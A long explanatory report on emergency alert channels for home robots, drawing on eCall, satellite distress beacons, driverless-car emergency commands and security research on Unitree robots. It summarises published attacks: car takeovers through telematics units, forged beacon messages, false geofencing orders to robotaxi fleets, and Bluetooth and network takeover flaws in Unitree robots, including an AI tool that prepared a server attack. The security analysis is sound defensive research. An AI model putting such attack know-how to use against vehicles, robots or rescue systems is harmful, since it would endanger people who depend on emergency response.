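None of this fixes eCall in cars already on the road. Sweden plans to close both old networks by the end of 2027, and The Brussels Times' *Certain 4G and 5G devices could lose access to emergency services* (2026) reports that Belgian operators will switch off 2G during 2028 and 2029. In Britain, up to four million cars and vans could have eCall that doesn't work, according to Highways News' *eCall praised for “untapped potential” amid concerns about false alarms*.

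Baldini and colleagues estimated that 28.8% of the older cars have a private emergency service that can use 4G. About 1.2 million have suitable hardware and need only new software, which some makers could deliver over the air. On these figures, roughly 46 million cars would still need another solution.

Add-on devices are the obvious candidate, but the Commission's study does not expect them before 2030. A phone app would be cheap, but phones are not built to survive crashes and may mistake other jolts for a crash. A dedicated unit would be more reliable, but the owner would have to buy it. Belkow also objects that making an emergency service depend on a private subscription breaks the principle that eCall should be free.

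The study therefore recommends that each country keep at least one 2G or 3G network until at least 2030. In a letter, EENA (2026) quotes European telecoms regulators as saying that some operators may have to run their old networks for longer than planned. Those operators would then pay to maintain a network largely because carmakers installed modems that became obsolete before the cars did. Robot makers should not expect operators to keep an old network running for a few thousand alarms.

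### From the phone connection to the brakes

An eCall unit needs a connection to the car's electronics, at least to detect that the airbag has gone off. EU approval tests cover whether the unit survives a crash, whether people can hear the operator and whether the unit is traceable. None appears to cover whether someone who hacked the unit could then control the car.

In 2011 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Washington broke into an ordinary family car by phoning it. The car's communication unit could receive data as sound during a call, much as eCall sends it. The software that decoded the sound had a memory error, and weak authentication let the researchers exploit it. They could run their own programs on the unit, send commands to the car's other computers, including those controlling the brakes, and listen through the cabin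 microphone.

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached the entertainment system of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. A chip separated that system from the network that controls the car, but the chip accepted new software without checking who had written it. After replacing the chip's software, they could cut power to the wheels on a motorway and disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

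Neither team attacked a 112 eCall unit, and both cars are now more than a decade old. A United Nations regulation now requires carmakers to manage such risks, and it has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A dormant SIM would also have stopped the 2011 phone call, because nobody can call a unit that has not joined the network. A dormant SIM would offer much less protection in a car whose only modem is always connected for the maker's other services.

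Add-on devices can cause problems even without an attack. Belkow notes that a device connected to the car's sensors could generate extra traffic on the car's internal network. A data diode like the one in the robot's alarm module would prevent this, and would also stop an attacker who had taken over the unit from reaching the brakes. eCall could probably use one, since its unit mainly needs to receive a crash signal and a few facts about the car.

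### What a robot could borrow

eCall's button, small fixed message and dormant modem would all work in a robot, and the robot's alarm module already has a version of each. Unlike that module, eCall does not sign its messages, so the operator cannot reliably detect a device impersonating someone else's car.

The crash sensor is much harder to copy. An airbag goes off after a violent impact and very rarely otherwise, and a robot has no equally clear signal for an assault. A hard fall is closer to a crash, but a robot could mistake someone dropping onto a sofa or exercising on the floor for a fall.

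Some of eCall's helpful features would be dangerous in that kitchen. The requirements that Belkow lists for add-on devices include a sound when the call starts and ten seconds in which the user can cancel it. These features help a car's user stop an accidental call, but in the flat they would warn the attacker and give him time to cancel a real one. The operator's voice would also reveal the call, so a robot would need a silent mode in which the operator can listen without speaking. Because that mode would make it easy to spy on a household, only the hardwired button should be able to start it.

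eCall also depends on an agreement that no robot maker could reach alone. The EU required call centres to be ready about six months before cars had to start calling them, and gave every car the same number to dial and the same message to send. Until a government does this for robots, makers will have to send alerts to private monitoring firms. An owner who stops paying could then lose the alarm altogether, because a robot has no free 112 service to fall back on.

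## Distress beacons on ships, aircraft and people

A distress beacon can call for help where there is no phone network, and its owner pays no subscription. In March 2025 a skier who had frostbite and could not move sent a distress signal from Ridgway, Colorado. According to Fox Weather's *From sea to land*, the Air Force Rescue Coordination Center received the alert and contacted the state's search and rescue association, which sent a team to the skier's coordinates. Many beacons cannot receive a reply, so their owners don't know that the alert worked until rescuers arrive.

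The satellites and ground stations that relay these alerts belong to Cospas-Sarsat, an international programme with 45 participating countries and agencies. In its latest status report, Cospas-Sarsat (2026) estimates that there were about 3.35 million beacons worldwide at the end of 2024. That year its alerts helped rescuers save 3,211 people in 1,171 incidents, bringing the total since 1982 to at least 67,000. Rescuers would probably have found some of these people without the alerts, but these are counts of actual rescues, while the figures for eCall are forecasts.

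A crash can switch on an aircraft's beacon, and water can switch on a ship's. People can also switch on a beacon by hand, so no AI has to judge whether there is an emergency.

### A half-second message

Cospas-Sarsat (2025) requires ordinary beacons to transmit between 406.0 and 406.1 MHz, a band that international rules set aside for this purpose. Each transmission lasts about half a second, starting with 0.16 seconds of plain radio signal, followed by 112 or 144 bits of data at 400 bits per second. The beacon repeats this about every 50 seconds for at least 24 hours. It transmits for only about 15 minutes a day, which saves the battery.

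The longer message is 18 bytes, compared with 140 for eCall. Costin, Khandker and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity of COSPAS-SARSAT and EPIRB*, show its layout:

| Bits | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | Fixed pattern that marks the start |
| 25–26 | Type of message |
| 27–36 | Country code |
| 37–85 | The beacon's identity, sometimes with its position |
| 86–106 | Code for correcting errors in the fields above |
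| 107–132 | Position or other details |
| 133–144 | Code for correcting errors in those details |

A beacon without a receiver cannot check whether another beacon is already transmitting. The specification therefore makes the interval between messages random, from 47.5 to 52.5 seconds. If the interval were fixed, two beacons whose messages overlapped once would keep overlapping. Randomizing it reduces the chance that their next messages also overlap to about one in five. A transmit-only robot alarm would also need a random interval, especially if a single power cut could set off every alarm in a building.

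More than 80% of beacons have a satellite navigation receiver and can include their position in the message. Ground stations can also locate a beacon from its signal alone. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometres per second, which shifts the frequency it receives by up to

f × v / c ≈ 406 MHz × 7 / 300,000 ≈ 9.5 kHz

where f is the beacon's frequency, v the satellite's speed and c the speed of light. The frequency is higher as the satellite approaches and lower as it moves away. The pattern reveals the beacon's position, but it fits two places, one on each side of the satellite's path. Sindou (2026), in *Status of the Cospas-Sarsat Programme*, shows a sample alert from an aircraft beacon registered in Saudi Arabia. The calculation gave a 69% probability that the beacon was in Tibet and 31% that it was in Saudi Arabia. The beacon's own navigation receiver put it about two kilometres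 from the Tibetan position.

Several satellites in medium orbit can receive the same message, and ground stations compare its arrival times and frequencies to find the beacon. *U.S. Search and Rescue Satellite-Aided Tracking (SARSAT) Overview* (Texiera and Foster, 2026) describes a small plane that crash-landed in trees in Maine in 2017. The medium-orbit system located the plane's beacon 40 minutes before the older satellites did. The medium-orbit system's first alert was accurate to within 0.78 kilometres, compared with 3.1 kilometres for the low-orbit system.

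### From the satellite to a rescue team

The American part of the system involves the weather and ocean agency NOAA, the Coast Guard and the Air Force. According to NOAA's *Our Joint Partnership with Cospas-Sarsat*, the satellite relays the beacon's signal to a ground station, which calculates the position and sends it to a mission control centre. That centre forwards the alert to the rescue coordination centre for the area, which organises the search. If the beacon is registered in another country, that country's mission control centre also receives a notice.

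Mission control centres merge duplicate alerts and add the owner's registration details. According to Texiera and Foster's slides, this process is fully automatic.

The weak point in an alert's route is often the end, where someone has to respond. Mission control centres regularly test whether national rescue contacts respond. A test succeeds only if the contact sends the requested reply; an automatic acknowledgement doesn't count. Cospas-Sarsat reports that of the 165 contacts tested in 2024, about 7% never responded and another 15% failed at least half of their tests. A robot maker should test its monitoring firm in the same way, because an alert can be transmitted successfully and still go unread.

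### False alerts and the telephone

In 2024, 28 out of every 29 beacon alerts (96.6%) were false. There were 1,171 real incidents, which implies nearly 33,000 false alerts, or about one per beacon every 100 years. Each imaginary robot in the earlier calculation sent a false alert every 27 years, and each car with eCall sent one about every 60 years. False alerts still make up a larger share of beacon alerts than of eCall alerts because real emergencies are so rare, at about one per beacon every 2,900 years.

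The American figures are slightly worse. BoatUS, a boat owners' association, reports that the US mission control centre received 22,248 activations in one year, of which fewer than 2% were real distress calls and the rest were false or undetermined.

Most false alerts happen during testing, handling, repair and installation, according to NOAA's *Preventing False Alerts*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *False Alerts or Accidental Activations* also lists faulty batteries and knocks to stored beacons as causes. Some owners cause false alerts by throwing away old beacons with the batteries still inside. An older NOAA page, *Prevent False Alerts*, says that people, including some Coast Guard safety inspectors, set off ships' beacons by lifting them out of their brackets to check the registration sticker.

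The system copes with false alarms because a beacon's identity code leads to a registration record. American records can include the owner's emergency contacts, a description of the boat or aircraft, and medical concerns. US law requires owners of ships' beacons to register them, and DVIDS's *Maintenance window scheduled to begin at February 14th* says they must confirm their details every two years. When an alert arrives, the rescue centre can phone the owner, who is often repairing the boat in the driveway. NOAA says a phone call resolves most accidental activations. The old analogue beacons were hard to verify remotely, so crews had to launch a search almost every time.

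Registration therefore does little to prevent false alerts, but it greatly reduces the effort spent on each one. When nobody answers, coordinators can also use the beacon's position to judge whether the alert is real. Backpacker cites a beacon at a recycling centre and another travelling by car through three counties. These checks take time, though, and a NOAA brochure lists the need to confirm an alert as a significant cause of delay.

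A monitoring firm for robots could also phone someone after an alert, but it should be careful whom it calls. In the Albuquerque assault, a dispatcher's call reportedly alerted the attacker, and a robot's registered owner may be the person the victim needs protection from. The firm should let every adult in the home name a contact who lives elsewhere, and call that contact first when the alert suggests violence. This will sometimes be slower than calling the home, but it is less likely to provoke an attacker there.

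People put up with this many false alerts at sea and in the mountains because a beacon may be the only way to get help. In December 2025, rescuers saved two sailors from a sinking catamaran almost 60 miles off North Carolina, according to CBS News. Someone in a flat usually has neighbours and a phone, so a robot alarm with the same share of false alerts would be harder to justify, except for people who cannot reach either.

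### Messages that anyone could forge

Nothing in the beacon's message proves who sent it. Costin and colleagues, at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, point out that the message has no digital signature, so someone could send a false alert with a real beacon's identity code. It also has no one-time value to distinguish a new alert from a recording of an old one.

The researchers demonstrated both weaknesses in a controlled laboratory, on one commercial program that decodes beacon messages. They also tried to crash the program with malformed messages, but failed. They did not test the satellites, the ground stations or the software in rescue centres, and they note that a mistake with this technology could waste scarce rescue resources. The experiments show a flaw in the message format, but not how well the live system would cope with an attack.

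The satellites locate the transmitter independently, which exposes a forged message if it gives a position far from the transmitter. This check does not help when the forger transmits from near the real boat. A phone call might then settle the matter, but a crew in a storm may not answer, and a rescue centre can hardly ignore an alert just because it could be fake.

Adding a signature would be awkward because a common type takes 512 bits, more than three times the length of the whole message. It would stretch each transmission from about half a second to 1.8 seconds, which would use more battery power and make transmissions more likely to overlap. Costin and colleagues plan to study lighter methods but think it highly unlikely that anyone will replace the whole protocol. They suspect that its designers, in the 1980s and 1990s, assumed that only states could interfere with satellites.

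Robot makers don't face this limit, because a mobile modem can send a signature's extra 512 bits in a fraction of a second. But a signature only proves which device sent an alert, so it would have stopped very few of the false alerts in 2024 if most came from genuine beacons, as NOAA's list of causes suggests. Hoaxes seem to be rare so far. The Coast Guard's Great Lakes district received 187 false distress calls of all kinds between January and mid-July 2026, of which only three were confirmed hoaxes (Zimmermann, 2026, *US Coast Guard Says Hoaxes and False Distress Calls Raise Danger*).

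Cospas-Sarsat expects to bring a second generation of beacons into initial service in 2026. These beacons will send more information, the system will be able to locate one from a single transmission, and users will be able to cancel an alert. Texiera and Foster do not list authentication among the improvements. If cancellations lack it too, someone could forge a message that calls off a real rescue, which seems worse than a false alert.

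Another new type of beacon tracks aircraft that get into trouble in flight. It starts transmitting within five seconds and at first repeats its message every five seconds, so if activated by accident, it sends many more messages than an ordinary beacon would. It sends a cancellation message when someone switches it off. The Cospas-Sarsat Secretariat wants airlines and manufacturers to avoid unintended activations "at all costs".

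### An acknowledgement by satellite

Some newer beacons can tell their users that the alert has arrived. Europe's Galileo satellites send the acknowledgement in their ordinary navigation signal, as GIM International's *Galileo Return Link Service Delivers Excellent Performance* explains. The system sends it automatically after locating the beacon, and the beacon then shows the user a visual confirmation.

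Confirmation that an alert was received takes 37 seconds on average to reach the beacon, against a target of 15 minutes, according to *Galileo SAR Return Link Service celebrates five years of saving lives*, an article by the EU's space agency, EUSPA. Slides by EUSPA (2024) show that this figure covers only the trip from the return-link provider to the beacon, so the wait after pressing the button is longer. The agency says the service has increased survival rates by giving people a psychological boost. This is plausible, since an injured hiker who knows that the alert arrived has less reason to set off on foot.

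CNES, the French space agency, describes the confirmation as notice that a mission control centre has received the signal. It does not prove that a person has read the alert or that a helicopter has taken off. A robot should also distinguish between these events, perhaps by showing "help is coming" only after someone at the monitoring firm has dispatched help.

Once a device has a receiver for one yes-or-no message, designers tend to find more uses for the link. Slides from EUSPA (2024) describe a planned service that would let authorised users activate, deactivate and test beacons remotely. Remote activation could help searchers find a missing aircraft whose crew cannot press a button. However, anyone who could forge or misuse the deactivation command could silence a call for help. In a home robot, remote activation could turn the alarm into a tracking device, and the violent partner would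 want to use remote deactivation to block calls for help.

Cospas-Sarsat is also designing beacons that can send and receive messages. Users could report how many people are in danger and what they need, and rescuers could advise them or learn that the alert was a mistake. Commercial satellite communicators already offer two-way messaging, usually for a monthly fee. Ryan (2026) reports in *Satellite Device Guides Cessna Accident Rescue* that one of these devices gave rescuers in Alaska a more precise location than the aircraft's emergency beacon did.

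A robot's alarm could have a much simpler return link, with a separate receiver that controls a small light and has no connection to the transmitter. Someone who forged an acknowledgement could then turn on the light but not stop the alert. A false light could still do harm if the victim saw it and stopped trying to reach a neighbour. In the kitchen, the light would also have to be where the attacker would not notice it.

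### Transmitting without a reply

A transmitter with no receiver cannot be hacked by radio, because no incoming signal reaches its software. Most beacons do have a receiver, but only for navigation, where a false signal could give them the wrong position. An attacker can reach even a transmit-only alarm through its wiring, so the robot's alarm module also needs a data diode and a strict message format.

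The drawback is that the transmitter gets no confirmation that anyone received the alert, so it has to keep repeating it, like a sender behind a data diode. If each message had a 50% chance of getting through, and losses were independent, at least one of ten would arrive 99.9% of the time. A beacon sends ten in less than eight minutes. But if a steel roof blocks the first message, it will probably block the other nine.

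Outdoors, if a mountain hides one satellite from a beacon, another may move into view. A home robot's signal would have to pass through a ceiling and perhaps six more floors, and an attacker could block it by shutting the robot in a metal cupboard. Rescue centres set up for shipwrecks and plane crashes are also unsuited to handling a fall in a kitchen.

The robot could instead use a short-range, transmit-only radio to reach a box in the stairwell or a neighbour's flat. The box would contain the mobile modem, which has to receive signals to work. Someone who hacked the modem could discard alerts, but would have no radio route back into the robot. The box would also be harder for a violent partner to unplug than the router in his own hall, though the neighbour would have to agree to keep it switched on.

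Jamming, which means drowning out a signal with a stronger one, would also defeat this design. Costin and colleagues cite research that found that public walkie-talkies in China caused massive interference with beacon signals on their way to the satellites. If ordinary radios can cause this by accident, someone could do it on purpose. A transmit-only alarm cannot detect the jamming or look for a clear frequency, and a digital signature does not help if the message never arrives.

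But the monitoring firm might notice the silence if each alarm regularly sent a signed test message. Suppose one message in 1,000 goes missing by chance. With daily messages, a firm monitoring 68,000 robots would have to check on 68 households a day, and it might not discover a jammed alarm until the next day. Hourly messages would shorten that delay but raise the number of checks to 1,632 a day. The firm could wait for two missed messages in a row before calling the household, but an attacker would then have up to two hours before it called.

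## Patrol robots and driverless cars connected to emergency services

In 2019 Cogo Guebara saw a fight break out in a park's car park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, and pressed the emergency button on a patrol robot marked "POLICE". According to Gizmodo's *Useless police robot fails to call for help when needed*, she pressed it several times, but the robot told her to step aside and continued on its programmed route, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean. She crouched in front of its camera, in case it needed to see her. Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, eventually called 911. Fifteen minutes later a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

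The robot was a K5, which the Californian company Knightscope leases out. Interesting Engineering's *Police Robot Ignores Woman's Call for Help in an American Park* (2019) explains that the button called Knightscope, whose staff then had to call the police. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said this was why the department was not advertising the feature. Sending alerts to a company first is defensible, and Amazon's speakers also do it, but anyone who reads "POLICE" on a robot will assume its button reaches the police, and every minute they spend pressing it delays the 911 call.

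Knightscope had about 70 robots in use at the time, in places from petrol stations to airports. In 2022 it moved further into emergency calls by buying CASE Emergency Systems, a maker of emergency phones. In 2023 the New York police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station and withdrew it within months. The robot had a button that connected people to a live person. Who answers a K5's button today probably depends on what each customer has arranged.

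### A direct link to 911

RapidSOS, which sells connections to 911, wants to let robots and driverless cars reach emergency services directly. Makers would link their fleets to its network, and RapidSOS staff would stand by to help passengers and talk to dispatchers. The link would also alert a car to an approaching fire engine so the car could pull over. Officials could take temporary control of a machine and guide it out of the way, or use a kill switch to pause or park it.

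RapidSOS describes these functions in a sales pitch and names no robot maker, car company or agency that uses them. It advertises a network of more than 23,500 agencies, but that figure doesn't show how many can command a robot.

Most of the offer also requires more than an alert channel. A dispatcher who wants to move a robot needs a way to send it commands, and an attacker could use that connection too.

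### Stalled cars in San Francisco

Emergency services want to send commands to driverless cars because the cars keep getting in their way. By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). In Austin, Texas, a driverless car blocked an ambulance after a gunman killed three people outside a bar (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*).

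On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars operating in the affected area that day. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars. The car eventually drove on in about 96% of cases, but somebody had to retrieve it in at least 63.

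One car blocked firefighters arriving at the substation fire, and another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The best-documented case began at 5:32 p.m., when dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and told driverless car companies to avoid the area, a message they repeated at 5:37. A Waymo car still blocked Grant Avenue and stopped an additional fire crew. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline at 5:43, and one of them was still on hold at 5:53. Meanwhile, the mayor, Daniel Lurie, was texting Waymo's chief executive about the same car, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports.

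Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than usual. Something similar had happened in June 2025, when five calls to the hotline got no result until the mayor sent a text.

Waymo reported that it suspended service at 5:55 p.m. This stopped new rides but did not move the cars already stuck in the road, and the city received the most complaints between 6 and 8 p.m.

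Another jam followed the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. One witness counted about 20. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow some of the cars. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) describes a letter in which Lurie told the state's transportation secretary that immobilised cars had blocked key streets and "ultimately" brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. The crowds and the closed bridge would probably have caused a jam even without the Waymo cars, though perhaps a shorter one.

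### What California now requires

California's new rules for such emergencies had taken effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks. They come from a 2024 law, whose text FindLaw publishes, and from regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. For driverless passenger cars, they give officials several ways to intervene:

| Method | Time limit | What it allows |
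|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | A person must answer within 30 seconds | The company stops or moves a car, or lets an official move it |
| Two-way voice device in the car | An official must reach a person within 30 seconds | The same |
| Emergency geofencing message | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes | Officials order cars to leave or avoid an area for a set time |
| Manual override, if the car has one | None | Police or firefighters stop or move the car themselves |

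A geofencing message identifies an area by its address, coordinates or something similar. The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but the law sets no deadline for the last car to leave. On 4 July, such a message could have kept more cars out of the Presidio, but it could not have cleared the cars that were stuck in traffic or out of power.

San Francisco was already sending avoid-the-area messages in 2025, so the main change under the 2026 regulations is that companies can face consequences when their cars don't comply. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that a company may lose part or all of its permit if its cars violate a no-entry order. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the notices carry no specified penalty, according to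 California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Companies must also report every "immobilization" to the DMV, including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But the definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes and then drives on by itself, the company may not have to report it. Most of the 1,593 stops in December would probably not have counted. San Francisco wants the details of those stops to plan for an earthquake, but Waymo says they are confidential.

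The 30-second limits apply to calls from officials, not passengers. In May 2026 Sherman Watson was in a stopped Waymo when two vandals attacked it and shattered the windscreen. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, Barmann reports. The state's rules require a way for passengers in danger to talk to remote staff, but that provision sets no time limit. Even with a prompt answer, it might have been unclear whether to move the car, since driving off could have injured the attackers. An alert channel for passengers would at least need someone on duty with the authority to make that decision.

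### What a stolen command could do

An attacker could send a false order of the kind that clears a street for an ambulance, and use it to clear driverless taxis from a hospital entrance when there is no emergency. By sending several false orders at once, the attacker could force a fleet onto the few roads left open and jam them. *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security*, guidance from the US cyber security agency CISA, lists injury and loss of life among the possible results of attacks on such vehicles.

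The law sets no procedure for checking who sent a message. Officials may use "commonly available communication methods", which could presumably include email, and the list of officials who may send messages is open-ended. When an agency wants to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the information the agency needs. The company could issue passwords or signing keys at that stage, but the law doesn't require this.

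California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which regulates commercial services, requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but lets them choose the method. A January 2026 draft of the companion rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines cyber security broadly enough to include the remote assistance systems that support the cars. RapidSOS promises "authenticated, time-limited" control for verified officials but does not explain how it verifies them.

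Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but the basic method can be public without weakening it. A digital signature would suit geofencing messages well, because a computer can check one in a fraction of a second. Calling the dispatcher back is also a good check on a quiet day, but it would work badly in a power cut, when the dispatcher is busy and the company has two minutes to act. The law already requires each message to include an initial duration, so a false order should eventually expire, though there is no maximum duration. Companies could also ask a second official to confirm any order that affects more than, say, 50 cars.

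A stop command is the safest one to give officials for a robot swinging its arms, but stopped cars were the problem on Grant Avenue. Anyone who stole a kill switch for the fleet could recreate the December jam. Responders usually need to move a car, and a command to do that is more dangerous if stolen than a stop command. The state distinguishes remote assistants, who give a car advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who brake and steer it in real time. A thief using an assistant's account would still have to get a bad instruction past the car's own driving software, but might not have to with a remote driver's account.

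The manual override is much harder to abuse on a large scale, because an attacker has to go to each car. It also works when the phone network is down, but it takes up firefighters' time. Under the procedure SFMTA describes, they first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker, and move the car themselves only if remote staff cannot. They had to do this while responding to the substation fire. City officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on responders for this work.

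### When a car cannot reach its helpers

Driverless cars are a strong argument against disconnecting machines after a security failure, because they sometimes need help from people. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes "request a confirmation check" from staff before crossing. If no one answers, the car may wait in the road.

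A lost connection was probably not the main cause of the December jam. The power cut did affect mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) treats lost contact with remote staff as the central danger. But according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and blamed delays on a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), not a software failure in the cars.

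A rough calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose N cars share c assistants, each request takes s minutes, and a car drives for T minutes before it needs help again. Once the assistants are fully occupied, each car stands still between drives for about

Ns/c − T minutes

With 800 cars, 30 assistants and one minute per request, the assistants need about 27 minutes (Ns/c) to answer one request from every car. If each car needs help once an hour, they have time to spare. If dark traffic signals mean that each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, it will stand still for about 17 minutes each time. These figures are only an illustration, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote assistants it has per car. Koopman estimates that it has a few dozen in total.

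The two problems can also occur together. Many people in the Presidio lost phone service during the July jam. "If there's no communications, it can't get the help, and it's stuck," Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco. Nobody has shown that lost service stopped the cars that night, but a crowd large enough to trap them could also overload the network they use to get help.

California's rules require a redundant communications network and a description of how the car will cope if the link fails. A second mobile operator helps when only the first one's masts are down, but it helps less when a power cut or a crowd affects both. Making cars less dependent on remote help is a better remedy, and Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts better. A car should at least be able to leave the traffic lane without remote help, which the rules call for "to the extent practicable".

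This argument for staying connected is weaker for most home robots, because a robot that loses contact with its operator in a living room can usually stand still without delaying an ambulance. The exceptions are robots doing a task that is dangerous to interrupt, such as lifting a patient out of bed. Those robots must be able to finish the task or put the person down safely on their own, since any connection will sometimes fail.

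Robot alerts would still have to wait in a queue, as calls to Waymo's hotline did. Suppose a power cut causes falls and confusion, and 1% of a fleet of 68,000 robots send alerts within an hour. If each of the 680 alerts takes five minutes to check, the monitoring firm needs about 57 people working throughout that hour. Keeping that many on duty every night would be expensive, so the firm would need staff it could call in quickly and a rule for which alerts to answer first.

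## The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that reports to its maker

The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that costs about $20,000, connects to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up. It then sends a status report every five minutes, even when nothing is wrong, whereas a driverless taxi contacts its maker when it needs help. The G1's maker, Unitree, is based in Hangzhou, China, and also sells robot dogs. Researchers have found several ways to take over Unitree's robots, and US officials have cited some of this work as a reason to keep new foreign robots off the American market.

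### What the researchers recorded

Much of the evidence comes from the security company Alias Robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes taking a G1 apart, copying its files, and studying its programs and network traffic. A shorter companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), explains what was in the robot's reports to its maker.

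The G1 encrypts its messages to the servers, so eavesdropping on the Wi-Fi would have produced only scrambled data. The researchers instead recorded the data inside the robot, just before its software encrypted it. They did this for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes long and contained:

- the battery's voltage, current, temperature and charge
- the robot's tilt and heading, and the torque and temperature of every joint
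- a list of which services were on, such as movement, voice and updates
- the load on the processor, memory and storage

A maintenance engineer would want most of this telemetry, but joint readings can also reveal a household's routines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that sending the data without consent or notice may violate European privacy law. Whether it does probably depends on whether Unitree can link a report to a particular household.

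Two programs on the robot keep these connections open and restore them within seconds if they fail. One sends the status reports and the other handles over-the-air updates. The update connection is more dangerous because anyone who can send the robot new software can change what it does. The researchers list tampering with updates as a possible attack but did not carry one out.

A third program, which handles conversation, connects to another server without checking that server's identity, so someone who could intercept the connection might pose as the server. According to the shorter paper, this connection can carry transcripts and control messages.

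### What they could not confirm

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in the shorter paper that their "limited telemetry inspection" did not let them confirm the most alarming claim about the G1, that it secretly sends sound and video to China. The abstract of the longer report nevertheless lists audio and visual data among the things the robot transmits. The researchers did find software that records from the microphones, camera and laser scanner, and a component for streaming video to Amazon's cloud. So the G1 has what it needs to send video, but none of the telemetry reports they describe contained any.

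The data rates in the shorter paper do leave room for suspicion. They are about 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. If sustained for the whole ten minutes, they would add up to about 107 megabytes, while three status reports total only 14 kilobytes. Nearly all of the traffic would then have been something else, and one megabit per second is enough for compressed video. The rates may also describe short bursts, or be wrong. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

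One could test whether the robot sends video by measuring its outgoing traffic for an hour with its camera covered and for another hour with the camera facing a busy room. Video of a busy room compresses much less well than video of darkness, so much more traffic in the second hour would suggest that the robot was sending video, even if nobody could decrypt it.

The G1 can also leak sound and video over its local network. Its internal programs exchange camera images, sound and laser scans without encryption, and the shorter paper warns that anyone on that network can intercept them. In the flat from the earlier example, the man who owns the router could spy on his partner through a G1 without using Unitree's servers.

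Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these findings. It develops an AI system for finding and exploiting security flaws, and the shorter paper concludes that humanoid robots need such systems to defend them. The team ran this AI on the G1 and had it prepare an attack on Unitree's servers. The servers rejected anonymous logins, and the team chose not to try the credentials it had recovered from the robot.

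The paper is also inconsistent about how secure the robot is. It calls the G1's security the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot, and a comparison table lists the robot as having no hard-coded secrets. But the text describes an encryption key that is identical in every unit.

The researchers reported their findings to Unitree before publishing them. Alias Robotics says in *Insecure Humanoids* that it was "initially overlooked" and repeats its offer to work with Unitree. Researchers who contacted Unitree a few weeks later had a much better experience.

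### Five ways to take control

The robot sends telemetry to its maker, and it also has several flaws that would let a stranger take it over. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who co-wrote the shorter paper, disclosed one of these flaws, which they named UniPwn. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

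A new Unitree robot receives the Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The software did not check this text properly, and all the affected robots protected the exchange with the same key. Anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the key could run programs with full control of the robot.

Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher then bought a Go2 and found two more flaws in October 2025, which Laflamme (2026) describes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*. One let a device on the robot's network run programs without proving its identity. The other involved the phone app, which stores ready-made actions for the robot in a database that an attacker could alter.

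Unitree answered the first email within a day, reproduced both attacks by 18 November and opened a formal reporting programme the next day. Laflamme praises the security staff as prompt and respectful, but thinks the company needs more of them. Unitree released an update to address the app flaw on 24 February 2026, almost four months after the researchers reported it. While the flaw was still unrepaired, a confidential description of it left the company. Somebody passed on a private link that the researchers had given only to Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. Laflamme thinks the person who posted it made an honest mistake.

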